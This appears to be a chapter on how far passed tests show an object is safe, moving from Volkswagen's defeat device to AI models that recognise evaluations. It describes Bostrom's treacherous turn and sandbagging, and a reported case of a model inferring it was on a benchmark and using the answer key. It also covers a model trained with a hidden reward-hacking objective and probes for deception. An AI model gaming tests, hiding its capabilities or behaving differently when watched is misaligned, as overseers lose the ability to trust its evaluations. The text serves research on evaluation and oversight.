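For several years, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that worked much as the third hypothesis describes. Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, or NOx, which pollute the air and damage people's lungs. To approve a car for sale, regulators in the United States rely on a laboratory test in which the car stands on rollers while a driver follows a fixed sequence of speeds that carmakers know in advance.

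The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) described Volkswagen's software, a type regulators call a defeat device, in a notice of violation in September 2015. The software monitored the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. During a test on rollers, nobody needs to steer, and the speed follows the published sequence. When the readings matched a test, the software ran the emission controls so that the car met the limit. In ordinary driving, it switched to a setting that made the controls much less effective.

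The engineers who exposed the gap were meant to show that low diesel emissions were feasible. According to a timeline by CAFEE (2019), an engine research centre at West Virginia University, measurements in Europe had found high NOx emissions on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, wanted to test diesel cars sold in the United States and present the results to European legislators.

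For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues checked three cars for fault codes and found none. They then put portable measuring equipment on board and drove five routes in California, on highways, in cities and in the hills. The state's certification laboratory tested two of the cars on rollers. The limit was about 0.043 grams of NOx per kilometre.

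| Car | NOx in the laboratory | NOx on the five road routes |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle A | 0.022 g/km, about half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Vehicle B | 0.016 g/km, less than 40% of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| Vehicle C | No laboratory test | Within the limit, except in the hills (about 10 times the limit) |

Vehicle A therefore emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much per kilometre on the road as on the rollers. The report's summary did not name the cars, but according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015), the two with the high readings were Volkswagens and the third was a BMW.

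A change in operational profile can raise a car's emissions even if it has no defeat device, so a gap between laboratory and road results does not by itself show that the car recognises tests. The BMW also exceeded the limit on hills, which demand more of an engine than the laboratory rollers do. But some innocent explanations did not fit the size or direction of the gap. Vehicle A emitted up to 90% more NOx while burning soot out of its particle filter, which is less than a doubling and cannot account for a factor of 15. Cars also usually emit more NOx after a cold start, but only the laboratory test included one, so this difference should have made the road figures lower.

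Even on the road, the result depended on the driving conditions. Vehicle B averaged six times the limit on a trip of nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State, but it met the limit on flat stretches with cruise control holding it at 120 km/h. If the team had driven only on those stretches, they would have recorded another pass. Thompson and colleagues drew conclusions only about the three cars.

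Regulators took more than a year to find the cause of the gap. Co-author Daniel Carder told an interviewer that the team had presented its findings publicly in San Diego in spring 2014. EPA staff were there, according to CarAdvice's *How a university team revealed Volkswagen’s emissions testing defeat device in 2014*, and the agency then did its own testing. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unexpected driving conditions, and announced a voluntary recall in December 2014. California's regulator tested the recalled cars and found that their emissions were still too high on the road. In the laboratory, it repeated one part of the standard test sequence over and over, and saw the NOx level rise as the run went on. On 3 September 2015, Volkswagen's engineers admitted to the regulator that they had used a defeat device.

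More runs of the standard test could not have revealed the software, because a car with it and a car that was clean everywhere would both pass. Testing more cars of the same model would not have helped either, because they ran the same software. The road measurements worked because the two hypotheses predicted very different results outside the laboratory, and the modified test worked because it departed from the sequence that the software was designed to recognize. The standard test was therefore a severe test for a dirty engine but not at all severe for a defeat device.

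Test-sensitivity was a plausible hypothesis. According to CarAdvice, Carder and his university colleagues had helped to expose similar devices in heavy-duty diesel engines made by Caterpillar and Cummins in 1998. A regulator who knew this had reason to give the third hypothesis a prior well above zero, and to do some of the measuring on the road from the start.

### Good conduct as an investment

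Volkswagen's software had to recognise a test in order to cheat. A person with something to gain may have reason to behave well in ordinary life too, because good conduct now earns trust that will be worth more later. Economists study this with models of reputation.

In 1982, David Kreps and Robert Wilson analysed a firm with shops in many towns, which faces a possible competitor in each town in turn. Starting a price war costs an ordinary firm more than sharing the market would. A few firms are "tough" and would rather fight, and competitors cannot tell which kind they are facing. An ordinary firm can therefore gain by fighting early, because later competitors may then stay away. As long as enough towns remain, it fights any competitor, as a tough firm would, so a price war is no evidence of toughness. Towards the end it has less to protect and fights only some of the time, so a price war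 becomes evidence of toughness, because a tough firm is more likely to start one. In the last town an ordinary firm does not fight at all.

Joel Sobel's 1985 model is closer to the problem of safety. In it, someone depends on an adviser who may be a friend or an enemy. An enemy gives honest advice as long as being believed in future is worth more to him than one successful lie. When enough is at stake, he lies, and the person he advises no longer believes him.

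The size of the stakes can be put into a small example. A company hires a bookkeeper for 36 months. The job pays her £1,000 a month more than she could earn elsewhere, and each month she handles one payment of £5,000. If she steals a payment, she keeps the money and her pay for that month, but loses the job at once. For simplicity, there is no other punishment and no interest. An honest bookkeeper never steals. An opportunist steals whenever it pays, and reasons as follows:

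1. In month 36 she has no future in the job to lose, so she will take the last £5,000.
2. In month 12, stealing would cost her £24,000 in extra pay over the remaining 24 months, as well as the £5,000 she plans to take at the end. Her future in the job is worth £29,000, so she leaves the month's £5,000 alone.
3. If a client unexpectedly sends £60,000 in month 12, she takes it.

Suppose the company initially saw a 10% chance that it had hired an opportunist. After 11 months without a theft, the chance is still 10%, because both kinds of bookkeeper were certain to behave well. If the company lets her handle the £60,000, its expected loss is £6,000. A payment of £20,000 in month 12 would not have been a better test, since an opportunist would have left that alone too.

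This assumes that every opportunist is patient, which is surely too pessimistic. Suppose half of them would steal the first £5,000 they saw. One honest month then lowers the chance that the bookkeeper is an opportunist from 10% to about 5.3%, but the next ten months do not lower it further. Good conduct at low stakes is evidence that the bookkeeper is not an impatient thief, and the company gets most of that evidence early. The company learns almost nothing about how a patient thief will behave when the stakes are high.

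The method that exposed Volkswagen would not expose this bookkeeper. The £5,000 payments were real, and a hidden camera would have recorded only honest work, because she expects the company to discover any theft whether or not someone is watching. The dangerous case differs from the observed ones in the amount of money. In Jackson's terms, she would not have been honest if the payments had been large enough. Nick Bostrom has argued that an AI system might both recognise tests and wait for higher stakes. An object that did both could pass laboratory tests and secret observation at low stakes.

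The company can learn from her conduct how she handles large payments only by entrusting her with one, and if she is an opportunist, it loses £60,000. A cheaper protection is to give her more to lose by stealing. A bonus of £6,000, due at the end of month 36 if no money is missing, would make even an opportunist leave every £5,000 payment alone, including the last. After 36 honest months, the company would still not know whether she was an opportunist.

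## AI systems that can tell a test from use

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom described an AI system that follows the same plan as the patient bookkeeper. He was replying to the seemingly sensible proposal that developers confine a new system, test it repeatedly in a simulation of the real world, and release it once it has behaved well for long enough to earn their trust.

Danaher (2015), in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, quotes Bostrom's answer at length. A sufficiently intelligent unfriendly system may work out that it will achieve its goals best by acting friendly at first, because people will then let it out. It reveals its real goals only once it is too strong for human opposition to matter. Bostrom called this switch the treacherous turn. The bookkeeper's employer learns from losing £60,000, but a treacherous turn might leave nobody able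 to use the lesson.

Such a system might also hide what it can do. Bostrom imagined one that underreports its progress and deliberately fails some of the harder tests to avoid causing alarm too early. Programmers could secretly examine its internal workings, but he thought a clever enough system would expect this and adjust its thinking. He saw only a brief opportunity to catch it, after it first thinks of deceiving people and before it hides that thought.

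### The Lance Armstrong problem

Holden Karnofsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, raised a similar difficulty that does not require superintelligence. In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, he imagines developers who notice that their system sometimes deceives them. Asked to make a website faster, for example, it writes software that falsifies the loading times. The developers change the way they train it, test it again and find fewer incidents. This result has at least three possible explanations:

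- The system has become less deceptive.
- It has become better at deceiving, so the developers notice less of it.
- It has become better at judging when somebody would catch it, and now deceives people only when nobody would.

Karnofsky named the problem after the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who won the Tour de France seven times and seemed unusually clean while many of his rivals were caught doping. More than five years after his last win, investigators concluded that he had used banned drugs throughout his career and run a very sophisticated operation to hide it.

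The explanation in which the system deceives only when it is safe to do so is less bad than it sounds because, as Karnofsky points out, the system will seldom find a safe occasion if auditors check enough of its real work. The bonus worked on the bookkeeper in the same way and had the same limit. Once AI systems have enough power that nobody could punish or correct them, audits no longer deter them. Karnofsky calls this the King Lear problem, after the king who judged his daughters by how they treated him while he still had a kingdom to give away. Engineers could catch Volkswagen by driving its cars on ordinary roads, but nobody can safely give an AI system a real opportunity to overpower humanity to see what it does.

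Armstrong's record of passed drug tests was weak evidence that he was clean, even before the investigation. Many of his competitors were using drugs, the drugs worked, and riders had strong reasons to learn how to beat the tests. These facts gave a spectator in 2005 grounds for doubt that a spectator at a village chess tournament would lack. The best-known philosophical objection to Bostrom is mainly about whether anyone has comparable grounds to doubt an AI system.

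### Danaher's dilemma

Danaher grants Bostrom's main premises for the sake of argument: that the first superintelligence could gain decisive power, that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, and that most goals would give it reasons to acquire resources people need. He objects only to Bostrom's argument for dismissing tests, which he compares to an argument in the philosophy of religion.

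Many philosophers have argued that suffering makes it unlikely that God exists. A fawn dies slowly in a forest fire with no one there to see it. Its suffering seems to serve no greater good, so it probably serves none, and a perfectly good and all-powerful God would not have allowed it. Sceptical theists accept that the suffering seems pointless but deny that it is therefore probably pointless. They argue that humans understand little about what is good and how one good depends on another, so God may have reasons that humans could not grasp.

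| | Sceptical theism | The treacherous turn |
|---|---|---|
| Belief under attack | God exists | A superintelligent AI could destroy humanity |
| What people observe | Suffering that seems pointless | An AI that seems safe in repeated tests |
| What critics infer | The suffering probably is pointless | The AI probably is safe |
| How defenders block the inference | God may have reasons beyond human understanding | The AI may have plans beyond human understanding |

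Critics of sceptical theism reply that the doubt it uses to defend God would also leave its followers unable to make ordinary moral judgements. Suppose a sceptical theist walking in the woods finds a badly injured child tied to a tree. Almost anyone would say that she should help. But if she has no idea which suffering serves a greater good, she has no idea whether helping the child would prevent a greater good, so she can't judge whether she should help.

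Danaher thinks Bostrom's doubt also spreads, but only to beliefs about AI. If a system can pretend to be stupid, people cannot infer from its apparent stupidity that it is harmless. On this reasoning, Google's self-driving car or IBM's quiz-playing computer Watson might already have become superintelligent by 2015 and been waiting for a wider release. Danaher develops two arguments from this, with opposing conclusions.

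The first is a *reductio ad absurdum*, an argument that rejects an idea because of its absurd consequences:

1. People should abandon or revise an idea that commits them to absurd beliefs.
2. The treacherous turn commits them to absurd beliefs.
3. So they should abandon or revise it.

He supports the second premise by arguing that engineers have long relied on inductions from tests of their AI systems, and that these have worked reasonably well, so it seems absurd to abandon them. He also thinks that Bostrom has simply applied to AI alone the Humean scepticism that people rightly ignore in everyday life. If the reductio works, deceptive AI may still be a danger, but the mere possibility of a treacherous turn does not discredit careful testing.

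The other argument is *a fortiori*, meaning that what holds in a weaker case holds even more strongly here. If Bostrom's scenarios seem outlandish only because people have no idea what a superintelligence could do, then he has not gone far enough. On that view, people should stop all AI research now and hope that no existing system has already made the turn. They could not even appeal to the benefits of AI, since a system that helps them today might be doing so as part of a long-term plan. Danaher adds that scepticism is more reasonable here than in religion. If God made the world, everything in it is some evidence of God's intentions, whereas an AI's behaviour in an artificial test environment is a very narrow sample.

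He does not choose between the two arguments. He concludes that the debate lacks an agreed standard for when a possibility is serious enough to matter.

Danaher is right that it needs one, but neither of his conclusions follows if people treat the doubt as a matter of degree. He partly concedes this in a footnote, where he says nobody should act on an infinitesimal risk of catastrophe but a risk of 5% or 10% might be enough, given the stakes. An engineer who gives test-sensitivity a prior of 5%, as in the calculation with three hypotheses, does not have to call her tests worthless or close her laboratory, but she does have to find out whether 5% is about right.

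Bostrom's argument also differs from Hume's in giving a reason to doubt some objects more than others. Bostrom describes a cause that would make good behaviour in tests stop afterwards, and most objects, including bread, have nothing like it. In this respect the treacherous turn resembles Jackson's lobsters more than Hume's loaf, because the conditions of observation would have produced what people observed.

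Still, anyone can invent a cause for a later failure. A kettle's maker might have built it to explode in 2031, and Marcus Arvan's counting argument can generate any number of such stories. The reductio is a good answer to somebody who relies on the story alone. The a fortiori argument has the same weakness, since it concludes that a whole field of research should halt because of something people cannot rule out.

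### From an idle doubt to a live one

At least three kinds of fact can justify giving test-sensitivity a substantial prior.

To make a treacherous turn, an AI system needs goals that conflict with people's, a way to tell a test from a real opportunity, and enough self-control to behave well in the meantime. Nobody had shown that the quiz-playing system Watson could represent the people testing it or pursue any plan beyond the next question. A large language model's training text can include published descriptions of how researchers test language models, so the model has at least the material to recognise a test. This does not show that it has goals of its own or any reason to hide them.

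Another kind of evidence is a record of similar cases, such as the defeat devices that regulators knew of before Volkswagen's. Among AI systems, the record is short and mixed. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident that Anthropic reported in March 2026, involving its model Claude Opus 4.6. The model was working on BrowseComp, a benchmark for web research. Because the questions were extremely specific and combined many conditions, it inferred that it was probably in a test, guessed which one, found the answer key and used it. The case shows that recognising a test can change what a model does, but the model was not hiding dangerous conduct, and its behaviour made it look more capable rather than safer.

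The third is selection for passing. To see why the history of a record matters, suppose a developer has 100 candidate systems. Sixty are sound, 38 are openly unsafe and fail the safety tests, and two are test-sensitive and pass them.

- If the developer discards the failures, 62 systems remain, of which two, or about 3%, are test-sensitive.
- If the developer instead retrains the failures until they pass, suppose that this cures 30 of them and teaches the other eight to behave well only in tests. All 100 systems now pass, and ten of them, or 10%, are test-sensitive.

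Retraining was worth doing because it made 30 more systems sound. But a pass is now weaker evidence, because the developer used the same test to shape the system and to judge the result. A buyer who sees only the passes cannot tell whether retraining produced them. The developer can preserve some of the tests' value by keeping some tests out of training, provided that they do not closely resemble the ones the system has already learnt to pass.

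The proportion of eight in 38 is a guess, and nobody knows the real one. But researchers can test whether current systems have one of the abilities the mechanism requires.

### Recognising a test

Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Recognition in this sense need not imply consciousness. Vishwarupe and colleagues stress that they make no claim about awareness in any philosophical sense, only that signs of a test have become inputs that affect behaviour. A model may recognise a test, say in its output that it is being tested, and behave differently as a result. These can occur separately, and only a difference in behaviour undermines a passed test as evidence of safety.

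The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, and warned that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. It also describes a wider "evaluation gap", in which results before release do not reliably predict usefulness or risk afterwards. The press release, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (AAP, 2026), adds that some models can change their behaviour depending on whether they are being tested, which is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

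The most direct way to measure whether a model recognizes a test is to ask it. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 transcripts of conversations and longer tasks, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. They showed the transcripts to 12 models and asked questions such as whether the output was likely to be used by someone or scored by an evaluator. Each model answered up to five questions per transcript, and the transcript's score was the share of that model's answers that pointed to an evaluation.

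They report accuracy as an AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen evaluation gets a higher score than a randomly chosen piece of real use, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The 12 models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 at the top. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest did best. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues had used a different set of 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and found values of up to 0.83 overall, and 0.95 for transcripts in which a model acts as an agent, using tools to carry out a task.

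Such figures depend heavily on how researchers collect the material. Every model that judged the transcripts rated real conversations with Claude as more like real use than real conversations with GPT or Gemini models. In an experiment with six models, which model wrote the replies accounted for about 11% of the variation in the scores for real use. Using a fixed set of questions could also lower a model's measured AUROC by as much as 0.08, more than half the gap between the best and worst of the 12 models. The transcripts of real use came from public collections, which may look quite different from any one company's private traffic.

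Li and colleagues treat their result as an upper bound on how well models recognise tests without prompting, since a model that cannot identify a test when asked is unlikely to do so unasked. This assumes the model answers honestly, which they note that neither they nor anyone before them has checked. A system that hid its abilities, as Bostrom imagined, would also hide its ability to recognise tests.

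Suppose that a test-sensitive system distinguishes tests from real use with an AUROC of 0.89 and misbehaves only when the signs of a test are weak. If it is cautious enough to misbehave in only one test out of 1,000 on average, it has a 37% chance of passing all 1,000 tests. But because it recognizes tests imperfectly, this caution also makes it behave well in many real cases that look a little like tests. The table assumes that the strength of the signs follows a bell curve of the same width in tests and in real use.

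| AUROC | Real cases in which the system would misbehave |
|---|---|
| 0.76 | 2% |
| 0.89 | 9% |
| 0.95 | 22% |
| 1 | 100% |

A system at the level of the best model in the study would therefore have to behave well in about 91% of real use to pass nearly all its tests. That limits the damage from many small harms, but it is much less reassuring if the system needs only one opportunity to do serious harm.

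An average over many benchmarks can also hide large differences between tests. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested whether models working as research assistants in a simulated AI company would sabotage safety research. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) reports that all the models were close to chance at distinguishing ordinary programming tasks run by the institute's test software from its staff's real use of Claude Code, a programming tool. When asked, the two Claude models could distinguish the sabotage scenarios from that real use.

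The institute had made its test environment realistic, but the task itself probably revealed that it was a test. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reaches a similar conclusion from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The plausibility of the task affected the models' awareness of being tested, but the realism of the scenario did not. This is a problem for safety testers, who want to know what a model does when it meets a tempting opportunity to do harm. Such opportunities are rare in ordinary work, so one that appears in the middle of a task looks like a test. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists evaluations that models cannot distinguish from real settings as a research priority.

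Researchers can also look for signs that a model recognizes a test by examining the activity inside its network, without asking it anything. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined six open-weight models with between 7 and 49 billion parameters. They used 16 pairs of short prompts, one announcing a real user and the other an AI evaluator, and calculated the average difference in activity between the two kinds of prompt. They then checked whether the same difference separated real user prompts from questions in an honesty benchmark. At the best point in each network, the AUROC was above 0.7.

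The paired prompts differed in whom they announced and not in the kind of task, which makes it less likely that this method only detects the style of benchmark questions. But benchmark questions and real prompts differ in many ways, some of which could still contribute to the result. In two of the models, the distinction was present before the developers trained them to act as assistants, and that training strengthened it. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) applied a similar method to 15 models with between 0.27 and 70 billion adjustable values and found that the signal changed predictably with size. If the pattern continues, larger models will recognise tests more reliably.

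### Saying so

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can count how often a model writes that it is probably being tested. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that this rate rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. The summary of a talk by Apollo's head, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025), gives the same final figure but takes its starting figure of 1–2% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, another company's model. A rise within one training run is much stronger evidence than a difference between two companies' models that training can make these statements more frequent.

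Other figures vary so widely that no single number describes a model:

- In some of Apollo's tests for deception, according to Li and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about evaluations in up to a third of the runs, far above the 1–2% in Hobbhahn's summary.
- For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the forum post *where we are on evaluation awareness* gives a rate of 10–15% in behavioural audits, up from 1–3% in earlier models. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card, the document that it published with the model, for a rise from 20% to 80% during training.
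- For Claude Opus 4.7, Vishwarupe and colleagues cite a rate of about 9% of transcripts in one of the alignment evaluations in its system card.

The rate at which a model mentions being tested depends on both the model and the tests. If a developer reports that a new model mentions tests less often than the old one, the difference may come from a change in the model or in the tests.

Heidari and colleagues cite a 2026 Anthropic system card, according to which an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment. The model had mentioned being in a test so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

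Many models rarely say that they are being tested. Heidari and colleagues asked their six models 1,000 questions from the honesty benchmark, three times each. At least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness that it was being tested, and almost all the others contained only weak or ambiguous signs. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), 11 out of 15 models treated their task as a test less than 5% of the time in every condition.

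A model's failure to mention a test, however, is poor evidence that it has not recognised one. In the six open-weight models, the strength of the internal signal hardly predicted which answers would mention a test. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and for most of the models a randomly chosen pattern of activity predicted this at least as well. Anthropic has developed a method that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that it detected signs of recognition in about 26% of the problems in a programming benchmark and in 16% of an evaluation involving destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share. They add that models mention a test substantially less often than the method detects signs of recognition.

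The forum post *measuring non verbalised eval awareness by implanting eval* provides contrary evidence. It examined models that researchers had trained to believe they should add type hints, which are optional labels in program code, whenever someone was evaluating them. The labels showed when a model had recognised a test, even if its reasoning did not mention it. By default, the models also put nearly all of this recognition into words. They left a significant amount unstated when the experimenter told them to answer immediately without reasoning. The design is clever because it does not rely on interpreting the network, but models with an artificial belief about tests may not represent those that learnt about tests in the usual way.

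### Behaving differently

Volkswagen's software recognised laboratory tests, which would have been harmless if it had not also changed the cars' emission controls in response. To find out whether an AI model behaves differently when it recognises a test, evaluators have to compare its behaviour in cases that look like tests and cases that do not.

Vishwarupe and colleagues call this difference the evaluation differential. For a given kind of behaviour,

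differential = rate in test-like conditions − rate in conditions like real use

An average over test-like and real cases cannot reveal the differential, which is the gap between how often a model behaves safely in each. If half the cases are of each kind, a model that behaves safely in every test-like case and in no real one scores 50% on average, and so does a model that behaves safely half the time in both. The differential is 100 percentage points for the first model and zero for the second. Developers often have even less information than this average, because their records contain only tests.

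In one worked example, a model deceives people in 5% of tests, and the developer wants to claim that it does so in at most 10% of real cases. If other evidence shows that the model deceives people 20 percentage points less often in tests than in real use, the real rate is 25%. The claim is then false, even though the test rate was half the claimed limit and seemed to support it.

Some conclusions hold even if a model behaves very differently in tests and in real use. If it does something dangerous in a test, it is capable of doing it. An upper limit on the rate of harm, estimated from tests, also holds in real use if the test conditions make harm more likely. Recognising a test may also make behaviour worse. Li and colleagues note that a model might act badly because it has detected that nothing in a simulation has real consequences, in which case the tests make it look more dangerous than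 it is.

The best evidence that recognising a test affects a model's behaviour comes from experiments that manipulate this recognition. According to Hobbhahn's summary, covert harmful behaviour became more common when researchers removed a model's awareness of being evaluated, and less common when they added it. The same project had trained models to reduce covert behaviour, and Vishwarupe and colleagues report that this training also made the models more aware of their situation. Part of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from better recognition of tests, which is the ambiguity that Karnofsky described.

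In a related experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic researchers identified patterns of internal activity that had grown stronger during alignment training, including some associated with fake or suspicious content, and suppressed them. Hobbhahn explains that suppressing some of these patterns made the model mention tests much less often and misbehave more.

These experiments are more convincing than correlations, but they can be hard to interpret. A pattern that responds to suspicious content may help a model detect both tests and harmful requests, so suppressing it could make the model behave worse by impairing either ability. Strong interventions can also damage a model's general performance. One of the models that Heidari and colleagues studied returned empty answers under some settings.

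*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites two studies in which models that spontaneously mentioned a test were more likely to refuse a request and got inflated safety scores. But a crude request for help with a crime both looks like a test and deserves a refusal. Mentions of a test and refusals would therefore be correlated even if suspecting a test had no effect on whether the model refused.

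A model's belief about what a test is for may matter more than whether it recognises the test. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* examined Qwen3-32B's reasoning on a set of safety questions. Sometimes the model wrote that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions, and sometimes that the user was testing its limits. It complied with the request 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it thought the user was testing its ability. A study that groups both kinds of statement together could find almost no overall effect, even though each kind has a large one.

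Several studies have found little or no change. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison of 25 models by Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues, in which only five models had rates of compliance with requests that differed by more than 1% between the two conditions. It also cites 2026 work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that stated awareness had a limited effect on behaviour.

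These results count against any claim that today's models generally behave well only because they recognise tests. If that were true, the gap should have appeared in far more than five of the 25 models. The results are less helpful to somebody deciding about a particular model, which could be one of the five. Knecht and colleagues' result also concerns awareness that models state, and unstated recognition could have a different effect. An independent researcher's post, *eval related prompt cues predicted refusal shifts across 32k*, suggests that it might. Across 32,000 responses from six models, the prompt's framing predicted changes in refusals more reliably than anything the models wrote about being tested. The author shared this work for criticism, so it deserves little weight until others have checked it.

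The evidence so far suggests that some models behave differently in some tests when they recognise them as tests, though nobody can yet predict how large the change will be for a new model. Test-sensitivity is therefore a plausible hypothesis for large language models, which it was not for Watson. Such a change falls far short of a treacherous turn, which would also require lasting goals and a plan for the future.

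If a model recognises only some of its safety tests, the rest can still count as evidence. Suppose a model passes 1,000 tests and recognises 16% of them, the share that Anthropic estimated with its method for the evaluation involving destructive coding. Discarding those 160 passes leaves 840, which raises the upper limit on the failure rate, by the rule of three, from 0.3% to 0.36%. If the model had recognised 90% of the tests, only 100 passes would remain and the limit would be 3%.

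This correction assumes that the method finds every case of recognition, and that the remaining tests are otherwise like the ones the engineer threw out. The UK institute's results give a reason to doubt the second assumption, since its models could identify the sabotage scenarios but not the ordinary programming tasks. If the most tempting tasks are also the easiest to recognise, the 840 remaining passes come mostly from mild ones, and the engineer still does not know what the model would do in the most tempting ones.

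## What other evidence can add, and how much is enough

An engineer who wants to know how an object would behave in untested cases needs evidence that would probably look different if the object were unsafe in those cases. The shutdown controller has passed 1,000 tests, but its counter may still overflow at demand 1,024, its program may recognise the test bench, and its relay contacts may stick after months idle. Different kinds of evidence can expose each of these possible faults.

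| Evidence | Counter overflows | Program recognises the test bench | Contacts stick when idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof about the program | Exposes it | Exposes it, if the specification covers real signals | No help |
| Record of how the controller was built | May mention the counter | May mention a test mode | May name a relay with a bad history |
| Inspection of the inside | Exposes it, if someone reads that part of the code | Probably exposes it | Only if the contacts look worn or dirty |
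| Real demands | Only after 1,023 demands | At the first miss | If the demands come months apart |

### Proof

Engineers can sometimes prove that a program behaves correctly for every possible input, including those nobody has tried. They begin with a specification, such as "whenever the gauge reads more than 65 bar, the program sends the shutdown signal within two seconds". They then show that the program meets the specification at the start, and that if it does so at any step, it also does so at the next. Mathematicians call this induction too, but it is a form of deduction, so Hume's argument does not apply to it. Engineers could not prove the second part for a program with the ten-bit counter, because it stops responding after 1,023 demands.

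The proof covers a mathematical description of the program, and engineers must check by other means whether that description fits the device. For example, the gauge may read more than 65 bar when the pressure is lower. A program proved correct would still have divided some numbers wrongly on one of Intel's faulty Pentiums. The specification can also be wrong. Ariane 5 was destroyed because its inertial unit shut down its computer after the conversion error. The specification required that shutdown, so engineers could have proved that the unit met the requirement and still lost the rocket.

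Zhao (2016), in *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, treats a proof as evidence that raises the probability that software is perfect, meaning free of faults. Simple enough software can be perfect, but nobody can be certain that it is, because the specification or the proof tool may contain a mistake. Suppose that a sound controller is certain to get its proof, and that a test-sensitive one, which recognises the test bench, has a 2% chance of getting a proof through such a mistake. The proof then has a likelihood ratio of 50, so it raises the odds that the controller is sound from 16 to 1, where they stood after 1,000 passes, to 800 to 1. A second proof from the same specification would add much less, because it would share any error in that specification.

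Some researchers hope to extend this approach to AI. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) describe a proposal by David Dalrymple and others to combine a model of the world, a specification of which states are unacceptable, and a verifier that checks an action or a way of acting against the specification. Bengio and colleagues call it an open question whether anyone can build this. The specification is easy to write for a controller with one gauge and one relay, but very hard for a chatbot, where the unacceptable states include persuading someone to do something foolish.

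### How the object was built

A record of how a system was built can show whether a suspected cause was ever present. If the programmers never saw the test signals, they could hardly have written a program that recognises them. Volkswagen's engineers knew what their software did, so complete and honest development records would have revealed the defeat device without any road tests. But a firm that hides such a device from a regulator will probably also keep it out of the records it hands over.

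The record can also show how well the same methods worked before. Zhao distinguishes two probabilities that people easily confuse. One describes a population, such as the 90% of programs written in a certain way by a firm that turn out to be perfect. The other is an assessor's confidence that a particular program is perfect. An assessor who knows only the firm's record might reasonably use 90% for both, but she should lower her confidence in the program if she learns that the firm wrote it in half the usual time.

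For a trained AI system, the most useful part of the record may be which behaviour the developer rewarded and whether it discarded or retrained the systems that failed its safety tests. If it retrained them until they passed, a pass is weaker evidence of safety.

In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, who will examine its models during training and internal use. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) lists the claims that one of them, Apollo Research, will assess:

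- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong evaluations and attacks do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- If a model reasoned its way to subversion, someone could detect the reasoning.

Only the second claim is about passing tests. To assess the first, Apollo will have access to training data, records of interventions in training, and saved versions of the models. It plans to publish its findings, including the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask it to leave out confidential information, but may not ask for cuts merely because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI, welcomes the arrangement but argues it falls short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised in September.

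### Looking inside

An engineer can find the counter in an ordinary program by reading its code. A neural network has no such code, so researchers have to interpret a very large number of adjustable values and the activity they produce.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues planted a hidden objective in a language model and tested whether investigators could find it. They trained the model to pursue high scores from the automated graders used in training by exploiting flaws it had read about in those graders. For example, it might add chocolate to a recipe where it did not belong because it had read that graders liked chocolate. The model also exploited flaws that it had never been rewarded for exploiting in training. Four teams who knew nothing about this training then looked for anything worrying in the model and its cause. The three teams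 that could examine the model's internals and training data found the hidden objective. The fourth team could only prompt the model and read its answers, and did not find the objective.

The comparison does not isolate how much the internals contributed. The successful teams also used the training data and prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, and only one team relied on prompts alone, which is too small a sample to show what people can achieve that way. The model was also built for the exercise, and a fault that arises by accident in ordinary training could be easier or harder to find.

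Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested a narrower method in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). A linear probe is a weighted sum of a network's internal activity, with weights chosen so that the total is high in one kind of case and low in another. They built probes from simple examples of honesty and deception, then tried them on situations in which the model Llama-3.3-70B concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety evaluations. From a wrong answer alone, an evaluator can't easily tell whether the model didn't know better or chose to fail. The probes separated honest from deceptive responses with an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.999. At a threshold where they wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses, they caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses.

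They still considered this performance insufficient as a robust defence. One difficulty is that deception may be rare. If a model deceives in one out of every 1,000 responses, a probe with these error rates flags about 11 of them, and only about one of those flags is correct.

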